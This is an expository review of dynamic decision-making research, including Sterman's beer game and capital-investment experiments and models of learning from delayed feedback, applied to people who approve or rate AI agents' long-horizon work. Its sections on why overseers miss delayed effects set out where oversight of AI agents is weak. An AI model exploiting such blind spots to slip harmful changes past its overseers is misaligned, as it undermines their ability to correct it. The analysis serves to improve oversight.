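# Delayed consequences and misperceived feedback: what dynamic decision experiments predict for overseers of AI agents

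## Delays, accumulation and feedback in decision tasks

A dynamic decision task is a series of linked decisions in which the situation changes both by itself and because of the earlier decisions. Examples are running a warehouse, treating a chronic illness and fighting a forest fire. Since the 1970s psychologists and management researchers have studied how people handle such tasks, mostly with microworlds, which are computer simulations of a dynamic system (such as a fire, a firm or a small town) that participants run in the laboratory. Participants often fall far short of the best achievable result, and researchers disagree about how much practice helps. The findings may be relevant to the newer job of approving or rating the work of AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal through many steps. The people who do this job usually have to decide before anyone can see what the steps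 lead to.

In 1962 the American psychologist Ward Edwards distinguished static decisions from dynamic ones. A weather forecaster who announces a 70 per cent chance of rain is making a static decision. Her forecast doesn't affect the weather, she learns the next day whether it rained, and her next question has the same form whatever she said. A warehouse manager's decisions are dynamic because Monday's order affects how much stock she has on Friday, when she has to order again, and customers keep buying in the meantime. Dörner and Funke (2017), in *Complex Problem Solving*, quote Edwards's account of what makes dynamic decisions hard: "an environment which changes while you collect information about it".

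Brehmer and Elg, in *Heuristics in dynamic decision making*, use a later definition, from 1991, with four conditions: the task requires a series of decisions, the decisions depend on one another, the situation changes both on its own and through the decision maker's actions, and the decisions must be made when the situation demands them. The last condition, real time, fits a fire chief better than a manager, and many of the best-known experiments do not meet it. It may matter less than it seems. Hsiao and Richardson, in *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making*, reviewed 33 experiments from 1978 to 1997 and found only one study that directly compared performance with and without real time, and performance did not differ.

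### Stocks, flows and a hungry diner

A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as the goods in a warehouse, the money a household owes or the unfixed defects in a program. Flows are the rates that fill or drain it: deliveries and sales, borrowing and repayment, new defects and repairs. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, writes the relation as an integral, which for weekly steps comes down to

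stock this week = stock last week + inflow − outflow.

A manager can change a stock only by changing its flows and waiting for the level to follow. *Modeling the dynamics of complex systems*, a primer for researchers in animal nutrition, describes stocks as the source of a system's inertia and memory, because a stock's current level is the net result of all past inflows and outflows. For example, a household that halves its borrowing still goes deeper into debt if it repays less than it borrows.

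Most orders take time to arrive, so a further stock sits behind the one the manager cares about. The supply line consists of the actions already taken whose effects have not yet arrived, such as goods on order:

supply line this week = supply line last week + orders placed − orders received.

The right size for the supply line depends on the delivery delay. In Sterman's example, a retailer who wants 1,000 units a week from a supplier that needs six weeks to deliver must keep 6,000 on order at all times.

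Sterman shows what happens when someone forgets the supply line by comparing a carpenter with a diner. A carpenter hammering a nail can check whether the head still stands above the board, hit it if it does, and repeat until it is flush. This works because each blow takes effect at once and the nail stays in. A diner following the same routine checks whether he is hungry, orders dinner if he is, and checks again the next time the waiter passes. The food is still in the kitchen, so he is still hungry and orders again. If the waiter comes by every five minutes and the kitchen needs twenty, the diner has ordered four dinners before the first one arrives.

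Sterman concedes that no sane person in a restaurant ignores the supply line, meaning what has been ordered but has not yet arrived. He also gives the example of a cook on an electric range who turns off the burner only when the food is done, though the heat left in the coils keeps cooking it. He concludes that whether people account for the supply line is an empirical question that must be settled case by case. In many tasks the delay is so short that ignoring it does no harm. In others the information is unavailable, as when a firm in an open market does not know what its competitors have ordered.

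The diner's routine is a feedback loop. Hunger leads to an order, the order leads to food, and food reduces hunger. Modellers call this a balancing loop because a change sets off events that counteract it, as with a thermostat. In a reinforcing loop, such as contagion or an arms race, a change sets off events that enlarge it. A balancing loop should keep a stock near its target, but when the delay is long and the manager neglects the supply line, the stock overshoots. She then cuts her orders sharply, the reduction also takes time to show, and the stock falls too low.

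### Why a late result is hard to read

A diner who orders a meal can meet three kinds of delay. Dead time is the interval before an action starts to work, such as the time his order lies on the counter before anyone begins to cook. The time constant is the time an effect takes to build up, here while the cook prepares the dish and the diner eats it. An information delay is the interval before the decision maker learns of the result, such as the minutes between the diner's stomach being full and his feeling it. All three seem the same to the diner, who notices only that he has ordered and is still hungry. Brehmer and Elg, from whom these definitions come, argue that in dynamic tasks generally the decision maker notices only that time has passed, and needs further knowledge of the task to tell which delay is responsible.

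The diner needs to know which kind of delay he faces because the remedies differ. If his order slip is lying unread, he should send the waiter back to the kitchen. If the dish is in the oven, he should wait, and if he has just finished it, he should stop eating. When the problem grows in the meantime, a long time constant calls for more action than the current situation seems to require. In Brehmer and Elg's case, a fire chief has to send enough crews for the fire as it will be when they arrive. People may do better with delays they can watch. Brehmer and Nählinder's *Achieving what cannot be done* suggests this is why participants in a fire-fighting microworld coped with crews moving slowly across a map but had much more trouble with dead time and late reports, which they had to infer.

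"Feedback" has two meanings in this literature. Outcome feedback is information about how a decision turned out, such as whether it rained after a forecast. Action feedback is the way a decision changes the situation in which the person makes the next one. Sterman gives the example of a firm that raises production. The extra output lowers the price, makes labour and materials scarcer and may provoke competitors, so the firm makes next year's decision in a market that this year's decision helped to shape. Action feedback occurs whether or not the manager finds out which part of the market's shift she caused.

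It is hard to learn from experience in dynamic tasks because it is hard to work out which earlier action caused a later result. This problem, called credit assignment, hardly arises in one-off judgements. In dynamic tasks, results come late, after a manager has already made several more decisions based on outdated information. They also accumulate, so a small error repeated weekly shows up as one large surplus in the autumn, with nothing to indicate which weeks caused it. And they mix with the results of other actions and with events that nobody in the firm caused. If profits fall a year after an expansion, the cause could be the expansion, a rival's new factory, a dip in demand, or a price cut the manager made in March.

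Sterman calls the characteristic failure misperception of feedback, which means ignoring delays, accumulation and the effects of one's own actions when controlling a system. In his inventory experiment, most participants blamed outside events for swings that their own orders had produced. He thinks this belief also hinders learning, since people who blame customers have no reason to change how they order. The experiment measured participants' orders and the resulting costs, so his explanation of why they did not improve is a hypothesis.

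### Where the research came from

The modelling side of the field began with Jay Forrester, who gave up designing computers in 1956 and joined MIT's new management school. He first considered working in operations research but, according to Kleiner's *Jay Forrester's Shock to the System*, lost patience with it because he saw it as a search for "little efficiencies in the corners". The System Dynamics Society's *Jay W. Forrester and the History of System Dynamics* traces his new approach largely to a puzzle at General Electric, where employment at the Kentucky appliance plants rose and fell in a three-year cycle that managers could not explain. Forrester found that the firm's own hiring and layoff rules could generate the cycle without any push from the wider economy. Lane (2022), in *Fons et origo*, calls Forrester's 1961 book *Industrial Dynamics* the founding work of system dynamics, the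 study of such systems through simulation models of stocks, flows and feedback loops.

Forrester's models used equations to stand in for managers. In Germany, from the mid-1970s, the psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues had real people manage simulations instead. Their most famous microworld, Lohhausen, simulated a small town with more than 2,000 variables, and each participant served as its mayor for ten simulated years over ten hours. Dörner and Funke report that staying calm and being able to switch between analytic and more holistic thinking predicted who governed well, but scores on conventional intelligence tests did not. The German researchers called their subject complex problem solving, while writers in English mostly called it dynamic decision making. Hsiao and Richardson treat the two as one field. They found that a person's cognitive style had little effect, and that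 features of the task, above all delays and reinforcing loops, mattered far more consistently.

Berndt Brehmer in Sweden chose a problem of middle size, a forest fire on a grid of squares, small enough for the experimenter to vary one delay at a time. John Sterman at MIT brought the two traditions together. *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (Sterman, 1989) describes an experiment in which he took an existing economic model, removed the equation that set how much capital to order, and let participants decide instead. Another of his experiments used the "beer game", a simulated chain of firms that pass orders for beer from one to the next. Researchers can work out how well someone could have played in models of this size, which nobody could do with much confidence for a town of 2,000 variables. They often compare participants' results with those of a benchmark rule, a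 simple computed decision rule.

Researchers have disagreed ever since about what standard to judge performance by. Sterman asks how far people fall short of good control. Brehmer and his co-authors accept that people fall short, but note that they have lived with dynamic systems for centuries without control theory, and ask what rough methods they use to get by. Dörner and Funke worry that researchers have simplified their tasks so much, in some cases to two or three linear equations, that the tasks no longer produce the behaviour they were meant to study. All of these objections apply again when anyone applies the laboratory results to a workplace.

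### Controlling a system and judging an agent

An overseer here is a person or AI model that rates, approves or corrects an AI agent's actions. Oversight is hard when the agent is long-horizon, meaning that it works through many steps over hours or longer and its early steps affect later ones. Suppose such an agent maintains an online shop's software and proposes to drop a slow check on customers' addresses. The overseer sees that the tests now finish in half the time and approves. The change waits ten days for the next release, a delay known as dead time. Wrong addresses then accumulate in the customer records, forming a stock that grows as new orders come in. The returns department sends its figures at the end of the month, which adds an information delay. By then the agent has made sixty other changes, several of them to the same records.

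The approval was a foresight rating, given before the consequences could be seen. A hindsight rating, which the overseer gives after seeing the consequences or a simulation of them, would surely have been lower in this case. The question is whether overseers will make the same errors as participants in dynamic decision tasks: assuming all is well because no problems appear soon after an action, losing track of effects that are still to come, and blaming the eventual problems on something else.

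The experiments do not directly show how overseers would perform, because participants run the system themselves. Participants only have to remember their own actions, while an overseer must work out from a log what the agent has already set in motion. Participants in Sterman's investment experiment could see every variable of the simulated economy, with a graph of its history, and still did badly. Few overseers get such a complete view of an agent. Participants also have to deal with the results of their earlier decisions, whereas an overseer may have moved on to another agent before the results arrive, and so get no outcome feedback.

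Other differences favour the overseer. She only has to recognise bad actions, which may be easier than finding good ones. She can take her time, ask for a list of everything still pending, or refuse to approve a step until someone has tested its effects in a copy of the system. She also has no plan of her own to defend. It is hard to tell by reasoning alone how these advantages weigh against the knowledge she lacks, and the balance probably varies with the job.

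Judging and controlling also overlap. Someone who approves or blocks each step of one agent for a week controls the shop's software through the agent, with action feedback and a supply line of approved changes that have yet to take effect. A rater who scores recorded actions to train the next version of a model affects what that version will do, but through a much slower loop. Only a reviewer who grades a finished log and never oversees that agent again comes close to the position of the weather forecaster. The laboratory findings should apply best to the step-by-step approver, whose work is most like the participants'.

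## Formal models of learning from delayed results

Suppose the overseer of the shop's agent faces the same choice every week. Some part of the software has broken, and the agent offers a quick fix or a thorough one. The quick fix is worth 3 points in the week she approves it, because the shop works again at once, but it leaves errors behind that cost 1 point a week in weeks 3 to 8. The thorough fix costs 1 point now, since it takes the agent longer, and pays 1 point a week in weeks 3 to 8 because there are fewer breakdowns to deal with. In total the quick fix loses 3 points (3 − 6) and the thorough fix gains 5 (−1 + 6). The running totals look like this, with the week of approval as week 0:

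| End of week | Quick fix | Thorough fix | Lead of the quick fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3 | −1 | +4 |
| 2 | +3 | −1 | +4 |
| 3 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| 4 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | +3 | −4 |
| 8 | −3 | +5 | −8 |

An overseer who rates the fixes immediately rates the quick one 4 points higher. Waiting two weeks doesn't change her mind, because nothing further has happened. The two look equally good at the end of week 4, and she can't see that the thorough fix is 8 points better until the end of week 8.

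### Seven fixes in one weekly result

Patience would solve the problem if she approved one fix and then watched. But the agent makes a fix every week, and she sees only a weekly total for the shop. That total contains the immediate effect of this week's fix and the delayed effects of the fixes she approved three, four, five, six, seven and eight weeks ago, so it mixes the effects of seven actions. For this example the total comes to

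result this week = 5 + 4q − 2Q,

where q is 1 if she approves a quick fix this week and 0 if she approves a thorough one, and Q is the number of quick fixes she approved three to eight weeks ago.

If she always approves the quick fix, q is always 1 and Q is always 6, and the shop loses 3 points every week. Each fix gains 3 points and then causes six losses of 1, but she can't tell this from the record, which would look the same if each fix lost 3 points immediately and had no later effects. Ten more years of the same choice would add no information, because the immediate effect and the six delayed ones never vary separately.

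Varying her choices helps only if she varies them in the right way. Suppose she alternates weekly between the quick fix and the thorough one. Any six consecutive weeks then contain three quick fixes, so Q stays at 3, and the shop gains 3 points in every quick week and loses 1 in every thorough week. However long she keeps records, the quick fix will look 4 points better. Yet she averages 1 point a week, and she would average 5 if she always chose the thorough fix.

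A lasting switch misleads her too, at least for a month. If she has always approved quick fixes and changes to thorough ones, the weekly result falls from −3 to −7 for three weeks, returns to −3 in week 4 and reaches +5 in week 8. An overseer who tries the new policy for three weeks will conclude that it made things worse.

She could separate the effects by choosing at random, say with a coin. The equation has eight unknowns (a constant and seven effects), so she needs at least eight weekly results. Each result depends on choices up to eight weeks back, so the trial takes at least sixteen weeks. This assumes that nothing else affects the shop and that she already knows effects can last eight weeks. She would also have to approve fixes by coin toss for four months, and her employer may object.

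### Learners who assume too short a delay

Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman (2009), in *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning*, asked how much of this difficulty remains for learners who are much more systematic than most people. They had described an early version of the model at a conference in 2002, in *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, and the figures that follow come from there. A simulated plant manager divides 100 units of staff time among three activities, such as process improvement, maintenance and production. The payoff each period is

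payoff = A^(1/2) × B^(1/3) × C^(1/6),

where A, B and C are the amounts of time that are now taking effect. The best division is 50, 33 and 17. This is an easy problem by design, a single smooth hill that never moves, so a learner who keeps going uphill will reach the top. The manager has 240 periods, which would be twenty years if a period were a month.

The modellers gave the manager four different ways to learn:

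- With *reinforcement*, she credits each activity according to the payoff and the time she gave it, lets old credit fade, and divides her time in proportion to the credit.
- With *myopic search*, she tries small random changes and moves towards any division that beats her recent average.
- With *correlation*, she checks whether the payoff has tended to rise when an activity got more time, and shifts time accordingly.
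- With *regression*, she already knows the form of the payoff equation. Every few periods she estimates its exponents from all her past data and calculates the best division.

Under all four rules, the learner links today's payoff to the decision she believes caused it, which depends on how long she thinks the delay is. When there was no delay and she knew it, she earned from 94 per cent of the best payoff with reinforcement to nearly 100 per cent with regression and correlation.

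Rahmandad and colleagues then delayed the effect of the most valuable activity by up to 16 periods while the manager still believed that it worked at once. Performance fell under every rule. With long enough delays, all four rules, including the regression rule with its perfect memory and knowledge of the true equation, did worse than a manager who picked a division at random on the first day and never changed it, who gets 74.5 per cent of the best payoff on average. In 3,000 further runs with varied settings, each extra period of error about the delay reduced the regression learner's payoff by 2.6 percentage points of the best payoff and the reinforcement learner's by 0.7, though the regression learner still finished ahead on average.

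Many of the simulated managers also stopped experimenting. In the paper's example, a manager expects an improvement programme to pay off in three months when it takes a year. After three months output is lower, since staff have spent time on the programme, and she concludes that it isn't working. She moves people back to production, output rises, and she takes this as confirmation. Later, breakdowns increase and output falls again, so she decides that the best division of staff time must lie somewhere in between. Every small change she tries from there makes things look worse, and she settles permanently on too little improvement work. This outcome is partly built into the model, because its managers experiment less when recent experiments have brought no gain. A manager who kept experimenting wouldn't settle, but if she still assumed the wrong delay, she would misread the new experiments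 as well.

Rahmandad and colleagues concede that they did not model how a manager might learn the true length of the delay. This leaves them open to the objection that a learner with a false belief is bound to learn badly, and that a sensible manager would correct hers. They doubt that this is easy, noting that economists took decades to agree on the length of the delay in capital investment. The manager in their model also gets no signal that anything is wrong, because she has never seen the payoff she is missing.

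The results are less clear when the learner judges the delay correctly. The 2009 article reports that all four rules then reliably find the best division. The 2002 paper makes a more cautious claim, because a manager who correctly credits today's payoff to her decision of three periods ago learns how she should have changed the division then, but she may have changed it since. In that paper's runs, the correlation rule lost about 1.7 points for each period of true delay, even after allowing for errors in judging the delay's length. The overseer of the shop has the same problem, because the software has changed by the time she learns what a fix did.

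### Passing credit backwards

Computer scientists have worked on credit assignment since Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s, which had to learn good moves from games that ended many moves later. His solution was to let the player's own estimates stand in for the missing result. If a move leads to a position that the player already believes is good, the move gets credit at once, before anyone has won. This is temporal-difference learning, and in a common form the learner updates her estimate like this:

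new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [R + γ × Q(s′, a′)].

Q(s, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in situation s. R is the immediate reward, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the next situation. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. If γ is 0, the learner considers only the immediate reward, like the overseer who rates fixes on the day they are made.

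Denrell, Fang and Levinthal (2004), in *From T-Mazes to Labyrinths*, measured how much this helps. Their simulated firm searches a labyrinth of 1,024 positions, each a row of ten switches, and flips one switch per move. Only one position has a payoff. The firm has no guidance in its first search, which takes more than 1,000 moves on average. When it finds the prize, the last move gains value. When a later search reaches the position next to the prize, the move that led there gains value too, so knowledge spreads outwards from the goal. After 100 searches, a firm with γ at 0.9 needed about 22 moves to find the prize, compared with about 192 for a firm with γ at 0.

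Credit moves back only one step at a time, so Denrell and colleagues tried to speed up learning by crediting the last 30 moves. The firm improved faster at first but then stalled at a worse level than the firm that credited only the last move. Most of the 30 moves had been wandering, and the firm turned them into a routine because a success happened to follow. Denrell and colleagues call the belief that such moves helped superstitious.

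A more flexible method uses eligibility traces, a central topic of the standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The learner keeps a marker for each recent action. The marker goes up when she takes the action and then fades. When a result surprises her, she adjusts her estimate of each action's value in proportion to what is left of its marker. If markers keep 80 per cent of their strength each week, a fix made one week ago has a weight of 0.8, two weeks ago 0.64, three weeks ago 0.51 and eight weeks ago 0.17.

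In the shop, these weights are wrong. The fixes of one and two weeks ago have not affected this week's result, because their delayed effects haven't started, yet they get more credit than any of the six older fixes whose effects are arriving now. A trace measures how recent an action was, and recency is only a rough guide to cause. The mistakes cancel out in the long run if the overseer's choices vary irregularly, because the irrelevant fixes then precede good weeks as often as bad ones, but they don't cancel out if she alternates.

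Another way to deal with the delay is to tell the learner about some good steps in advance, as an overseer does when she rewards milestones. *Learning in Temporally Complex Problems* simulates this in a smaller labyrinth of 64 positions. Without guidance, learners who had practised for 99 searches needed 6.6 moves on average to reach the goal. One clue, a correct instruction for a single position, raised the average to almost 200. Clues made performance worse overall until they covered more than 23 of the 63 positions, because the learners had come to value moves that led to a clue, including moves away from the goal. The main simulations made the extreme assumption that a clue was worth as much to the learners as the prize itself. Raters make the same assumption when they give full marks for a visible milestone.

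### Why longer delays make the search harder

Temporal-difference learning works well in the labyrinth because the learner can see exactly where she is, but the shop's overseer can't see her whole situation. Two shops that look identical today may have very different months ahead if one has made six quick fixes whose harm hasn't appeared yet. To apply the method, she has to count the fixes whose effects haven't yet arrived, called the supply line, as part of the present situation. If she chooses between two fixes each week and their effects last eight weeks, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible recent histories, and she has to learn the value of each fix after each history.

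*Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning* (Rahmandad, 2008) simulates a firm in this position. Each period the firm chooses among three actions, which can be thought of as investing (0), carrying on (1) and harvesting (2). With a delay of four periods, the best strategy is to invest four times and then harvest once, which gives a payoff of 0 for four periods and 1 in the fifth. The firm remembers its last four actions, so unlike the plant manager it looks back the right distance. It still has 81 possible histories to learn, and with a delay of six periods it has 729. In the simulations, each additional period of delay multiplied the time the firm took to settle on a strategy by about 2.6.

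Most firms did not settle on the best investment pattern. Rahmandad picked ten runs with a four-period delay at random and ran them for 40,000 periods, and one firm found it. The others faced the same problem but adopted various repeating cycles, mostly five to seven steps long. The first few investments bring in nothing, so a firm that hasn't yet harvested rates them as worthless and often drops them for something that has paid a little. Once it has a cycle that pays, it repeats that cycle and rarely tries anything else. In the same simulations, firms visited 78 per cent of the possible combinations of history and action fewer than ten times.

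More experimenting helped. When the firms spent the first 60 per cent of the run choosing at random among the actions they had tried, then kept almost strictly to what they had learned, 96 per cent ended on the best strategy with a four-period delay and 84 per cent with a six-period delay. But the random phase lasted 2,400 periods in the four-period case, or 46 years if a period is a week. Few organisations could experiment for that long, and the problem would have to stay the same throughout. When Rahmandad changed the payoffs halfway through another set of runs, the firms did worse in the new conditions than in the old ones. Restoring their initial willingness to experiment made hardly any difference, because they soon went back to following what they had learned before.

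### From simulated learners to people

Simulations like these can show that delay is enough to cause failure. The plant manager never gets tired, forgets nothing she needs, has no favourite theories and faces an easy problem, so when she does worse than chance after someone lengthens one delay, the delay and her belief about it must be responsible. No experiment with people can rule out other causes as completely. But a simulation can't show that real managers learn by any of the four rules, or how large their losses are. The figures depend on the modellers' choices, such as how quickly the learner stops experimenting, and people can draw on knowledge that these learners lack. An overseer who knows that customers complain only after a parcel has gone astray doesn't have to discover that delay from the sales figures. Rahmandad and Gary have since tested people with delayed results in a simulated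 service firm.

Cleotilde Gonzalez, Javier Lerch and Christian Lebiere proposed instance-based learning theory in *Instance-Based Learning in Dynamic Decision Making* (2003) to describe how people learn in dynamic tasks. On their account, people store instances, each a memory of a situation, the decision they made and how good it turned out to be. People don't work out equations or a value for every possible situation. A beginner uses rules of thumb. As she gathers instances, she increasingly looks for past situations that resemble the present one and does what worked then. She revises the stored value of a decision when she learns its result. Gonzalez and her colleagues built a computer model of the theory, and its performance in a dynamic task improved in much the same way as that of their human participants.

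A similar learning curve is fairly weak evidence about delay, since it doesn't show which memories people revise when a result comes late. In the shop example, the overseer stores something like "checkout broken, quick fix, worked well" in week 0. The complaints reach her in week 5, when she is thinking about a different fault. Unless she connects them to the old decision and corrects the memory, it keeps its value of +3 and her memory of a thorough fix stays at −1. The next time the checkout breaks, she will remember that the quick fix worked. If people do learn like this, experience can make an overseer more confident in the wrong choice, because each week of prompt ratings adds another instance in its favour.

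## Sterman's inventory and investment experiments

Experimenters can use the beer game to measure how much attention people pay to actions whose effects have not arrived yet. Teachers at MIT devised the game to introduce management students to economic dynamics, and they had used it for nearly thirty years when Sterman analysed it in 1987. A team of four runs a beer supply chain, with one person each playing the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week, each player receives a delivery from the next player up the chain and fills the order from the next player down. The player's only decision is how much beer to order.

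Each case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and each case in the backlog costs $1 a week until the player can deliver it. Players try to keep the whole team's costs low. Orders take time to travel up the chain and beer takes time to come down, so the retailer, wholesaler and distributor wait at least four weeks for what they order, and longer if their supplier has run out. The factory always waits three weeks.

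Customers buy 4 cases of beer a week for the first four weeks, then 8 a week until the end. This increase is the only outside disturbance to the chain. Nobody tells the players about it, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. The others see the orders of the player below them a week late. Players may not talk to each other, but they sit around one board and can see how much beer is at each position. Every player bets $1, and the team with the lowest costs wins the pot.

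### The ordering rule and beta

Sterman supposed that a player orders enough to replace what she expects to sell, and then adds or subtracts something if her stock or her supply line (the beer she has ordered but not received) differs from what she wants. As an equation, this is

order = L + a × (S* − S) + b × (SL* − SL), or 0 if the result is negative.

L is the sales she expects, which she forecasts by moving her old forecast part of the way towards the latest order she has received. S is her stock minus any backlog, and S* is the stock she wants. SL is her supply line, and SL* is the supply line she wants. Each week she tries to correct a fraction a of any stock shortage and a fraction b of any supply line shortage.

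Dividing b by a gives β (beta), the share of the supply line that a player takes into account. The rule then becomes

order = L + a × (S′ − S − β × SL),

where S′ = S* + β × SL*. If β is 1, a case on its way counts for as much as a case on the shelf. If β is 0, she forgets an order as soon as she has placed it, and takes notice of the beer only when it arrives.

Suppose a player is 30 cases short and her orders take three weeks to arrive. Each week she orders two-thirds of whatever she thinks is still missing, on top of her regular order. The extra cases she orders before anything arrives depend on β:

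| Week | Ignores the supply line (β = 0) | Counts about a third of it (β = 0.34) | Counts all of it (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 15 | 7 |
| 3 | 20 | 12 | 2 |
| Total | 60 | 47 | 29 |

The player who ignores her supply line sees the same shortage of 30 cases every week and orders 20 more each time. She ends up with 60 cases on the way, so her shortage turns into a surplus of about 30. The player who also counts the cases on order has ordered 29 and only needs to wait.

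The factory player on the Grizzly team behaved much like the left-hand column, with an estimated β of 0 and a correction of 65 per cent a week. When the Grizzly distributor's orders rose from 4 cases to 20, the factory player's rose from 4 to 50. Her stock later reached 69 cases, when the distributor was ordering about 5 a week. On the Suds team, the factory player took full account of her supply line. Her distributor's orders were more erratic and peaked at 50 cases, but her own orders varied less than the ones she received. She cut them before her backlog reached its worst point because enough beer was already on the way.

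### Ten times the benchmark

Sterman collected 48 games over four years, played by students at MIT's management school and by business executives. The players kept their own accounts by hand, and he discarded every game with more than small errors, which left 11 teams and 44 players. The discarded games tended to have the highest costs, so the remaining teams were probably slightly better than average.

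These teams' costs averaged $2,028. Sterman's benchmark was his own ordering equation with the best settings he could find (a = 1 and β = 1), using only information the players had. It produced costs of $204, about a tenth as much.

Orders swung in waves about 21 weeks long, and the waves grew larger up the supply chain, a pattern researchers call the bullwhip effect. Retailers' orders peaked at an average of 15 cases a week, wholesalers' at 19, distributors' at 27 and factories' at 32, although customers never bought more than 8. Backlogs peaked at an average of 35 cases. A few weeks later the delayed beer arrived, and stocks peaked at an average of 40.

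When Sterman estimated each player's settings from her orders, his rule accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in orders on average. The mean β, the fraction of the supply line a player took into account, was 0.34, and only 5 of the 44 players had a β above two-thirds. When he replaced the players with his equation, using their own estimated settings, costs fell by only about 5 per cent, so erratic ordering explains little of the gap between the players and the benchmark.

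These figures come from Sterman's 1987 working paper, and he published the study in 1989. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, quote the published article's average weights as 0.26 for stock and 0.0884 for the supply line. The second divided by the first is 0.34, which matches the β in the working paper. The growth in order variance from one role to the next is also the same in both versions.

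After each game Sterman asked the players to sketch what customers had bought. Most drew a wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases and then collapsed. Few came close to the real pattern, and some refused to believe it when they saw it. Many said that better forecasts of customer demand would have improved their results, but a player who ignores her supply line will order too much even with a perfect forecast.

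The players' sketches of customer demand are weaker evidence than their orders. A factory player never saw customer orders, and the orders that reached her swung wildly, so a wave was a reasonable guess. It was hard for her to see that she helped cause the swings. When she ran out of beer, the distributor waited longer for deliveries and probably ordered more, which looked to her like a surge in demand.

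Sterman suspected that goods on order get overlooked across whole industries, since firms rarely know what their competitors have on order. He called the idea that managers forget their own goods on order "not credible". The game can't settle his suspicion about industries, which would have to be checked against firms' order records.

### An economy with nothing hidden

Sterman's investment experiment, published the same year, removed the teammates, hidden demand and time pressure that beer game players can blame for poor results. The 49 participants, who included MIT students, economists and company presidents, each played alone, with no time limit and every variable on the screen. Each managed the part of a simulated economy that makes capital goods such as machinery, and decided every two simulated years how much new capital this sector should order for itself.

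The sector can initially make 500 units per period. Consumer-goods firms order 450 units, and the sector orders 50 to replace the tenth of its own machines that wears out. In the third period, the consumer-goods firms raise their orders to 500 and keep them there. The participant's score is the average gap between the production customers want and the sector's capacity, so lower scores are better.

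The task is hard because the sector makes its own machines. An order for more capacity adds to the work of existing machines, so it makes the shortage worse until the new machines arrive. The sector also has to settle at about 556 units of capacity (500 ÷ 0.9) to supply the 500 units its customers want, because a tenth of its capacity needs replacing each period.

Perfect play gives a score of 19 and brings the economy back into balance five periods after the change. The participants averaged 591, 31 times as high. One person scored more than 8,000, and without that run the average was 432, still about 23 times the best possible score. The most successful participant scored 78. Only 4 of the 49 brought the economy back into balance within the 36 periods, which represent 72 years.

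In a typical run, the participant responded to the 50-unit rise in demand by ordering 150 units. Unfilled orders piled up, which seemed to require still more capacity, and six years later the participant was ordering 500 units at a time. Capacity caught up with demand after about a decade and the backlog vanished, but the machines already on order kept arriving. The sector ended up with more than three times its original capacity. The participant then ordered nothing and waited 24 years for the surplus to wear out.

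A version of the same ordering rule accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in what people ordered. In 27 of the 49 runs, the weight on the supply line was zero or too small to distinguish from zero. People who corrected shortages aggressively and paid little attention to capital on order had the worst scores. Many of the participants had studied economics or control theory.

Sterman also found that participants overlooked how their own orders raised demand. When he ran the rule with the participants' average settings in an economy where the sector's orders no longer added to demand for its own products, the economy returned to balance quickly and without waves. The same way of ordering would therefore suit a small firm that buys its machines from others, because its orders barely affect the market, but it fails when a sector's orders add to demand for its own products. One participant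 waited out a long surplus until capacity had fallen to 570 units, and then ordered 60 to cover the next period's wear, apparently expecting demand to stay at 500. The order raised demand to 560 just as capacity fell to 510, and a second boom began.

An overseer of an AI agent may create the same kind of loop. If she approves quick fixes whose errors become next month's repair requests, she adds to the workload that makes quick fixes look necessary.

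### Known demand and shared stock figures

Some of the over-ordering in the beer game could be sensible. Customer demand changes without warning, and theorists had shown that even rational managers amplify swings in demand when they have to forecast from recent orders, because they order more than they sell when sales rise. Croson and Donohue therefore told all the players that customers would buy between 0 and 8 cases each week, with every number equally likely, and left this written on the board throughout the game. A player who knows this has no reason to raise her forecast after a busy week. Her best policy is to order exactly what was ordered from her, which would keep the swings from growing.

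Croson and Donohue had 44 business undergraduates play in 11 teams for 48 simulated weeks, on computers that prevented accounting errors. They paid each player $5 plus up to $20, depending on the team's costs. Orders still varied more at the higher of two neighbouring positions in the supply chain in 27 of 33 comparisons. On average, players ordered 0.24 of a case more for each case missing from their stock, and only 0.03 of a case less for each case already on order. Both numbers should have been 1. All 44 players gave less weight to cases on order than to their stock.

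To test whether real inventory managers do better, Croson and Donohue ran a looser version of the experiment with members of a logistics association. They dropped the team with the worst results because two of its members colluded. Of the 16 professionals who remained, 15 gave too little weight to their supply line. The swings grew less than they had among the students, but the professionals played unpaid and many already knew the game, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from job experience.

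In their second experiment, another 44 students saw a bar chart of all four players' stocks and backlogs, which the computer updated every week. The variance of orders changed as follows:

| Role | Stocks hidden | Stocks shared | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 10.7 | 10.1 | 6% |
| Wholesaler | 18.6 | 17.0 | 9% |
| Distributor | 47.8 | 23.2 | 52% |
| Factory | 58.0 | 36.4 | 37% |

The chart helped the players furthest from the customer and hardly changed the others' orders. Croson and Donohue think distributors and factories used it to see what the players below them would soon need. Even with the chart, 42 of the 44 players neglected the supply line. It was only a partial test of whether better information would correct this, though, because it showed a player whether her supplier had run out but not the beer already on its way to her.

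### Distrust of partners

A player who knows what customers will buy may still not know what her teammates will do, and may over-order because she expects the wholesaler to panic. Croson, Donohue and colleagues, including Sterman, tested this explanation in four further experiments in *Order Stability in Supply Chains* (2014).

They began with the simplest beer game they could make. Customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, everyone knew it, and the chain started in balance with no stock and no backlog. It would have stayed in balance if all four players had ordered 4 cases every week. But orders swung and the swings grew, and many players said in questionnaires afterwards that they had been unable to predict their teammates. One player can start the swings by ordering a few extra cases as insurance. Her supplier has no stock to send, so a backlog develops and deliveries slow down, and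 anyone who ignores the supply line then orders more.

The researchers next announced the best policy to all four players, so each knew the others knew it. In another experiment, one person played with three computers that followed the policy. Orders swung significantly less in both experiments than in the first. In the final experiment, a modest starting stock also helped by absorbing the first mistakes before they became backlogs.

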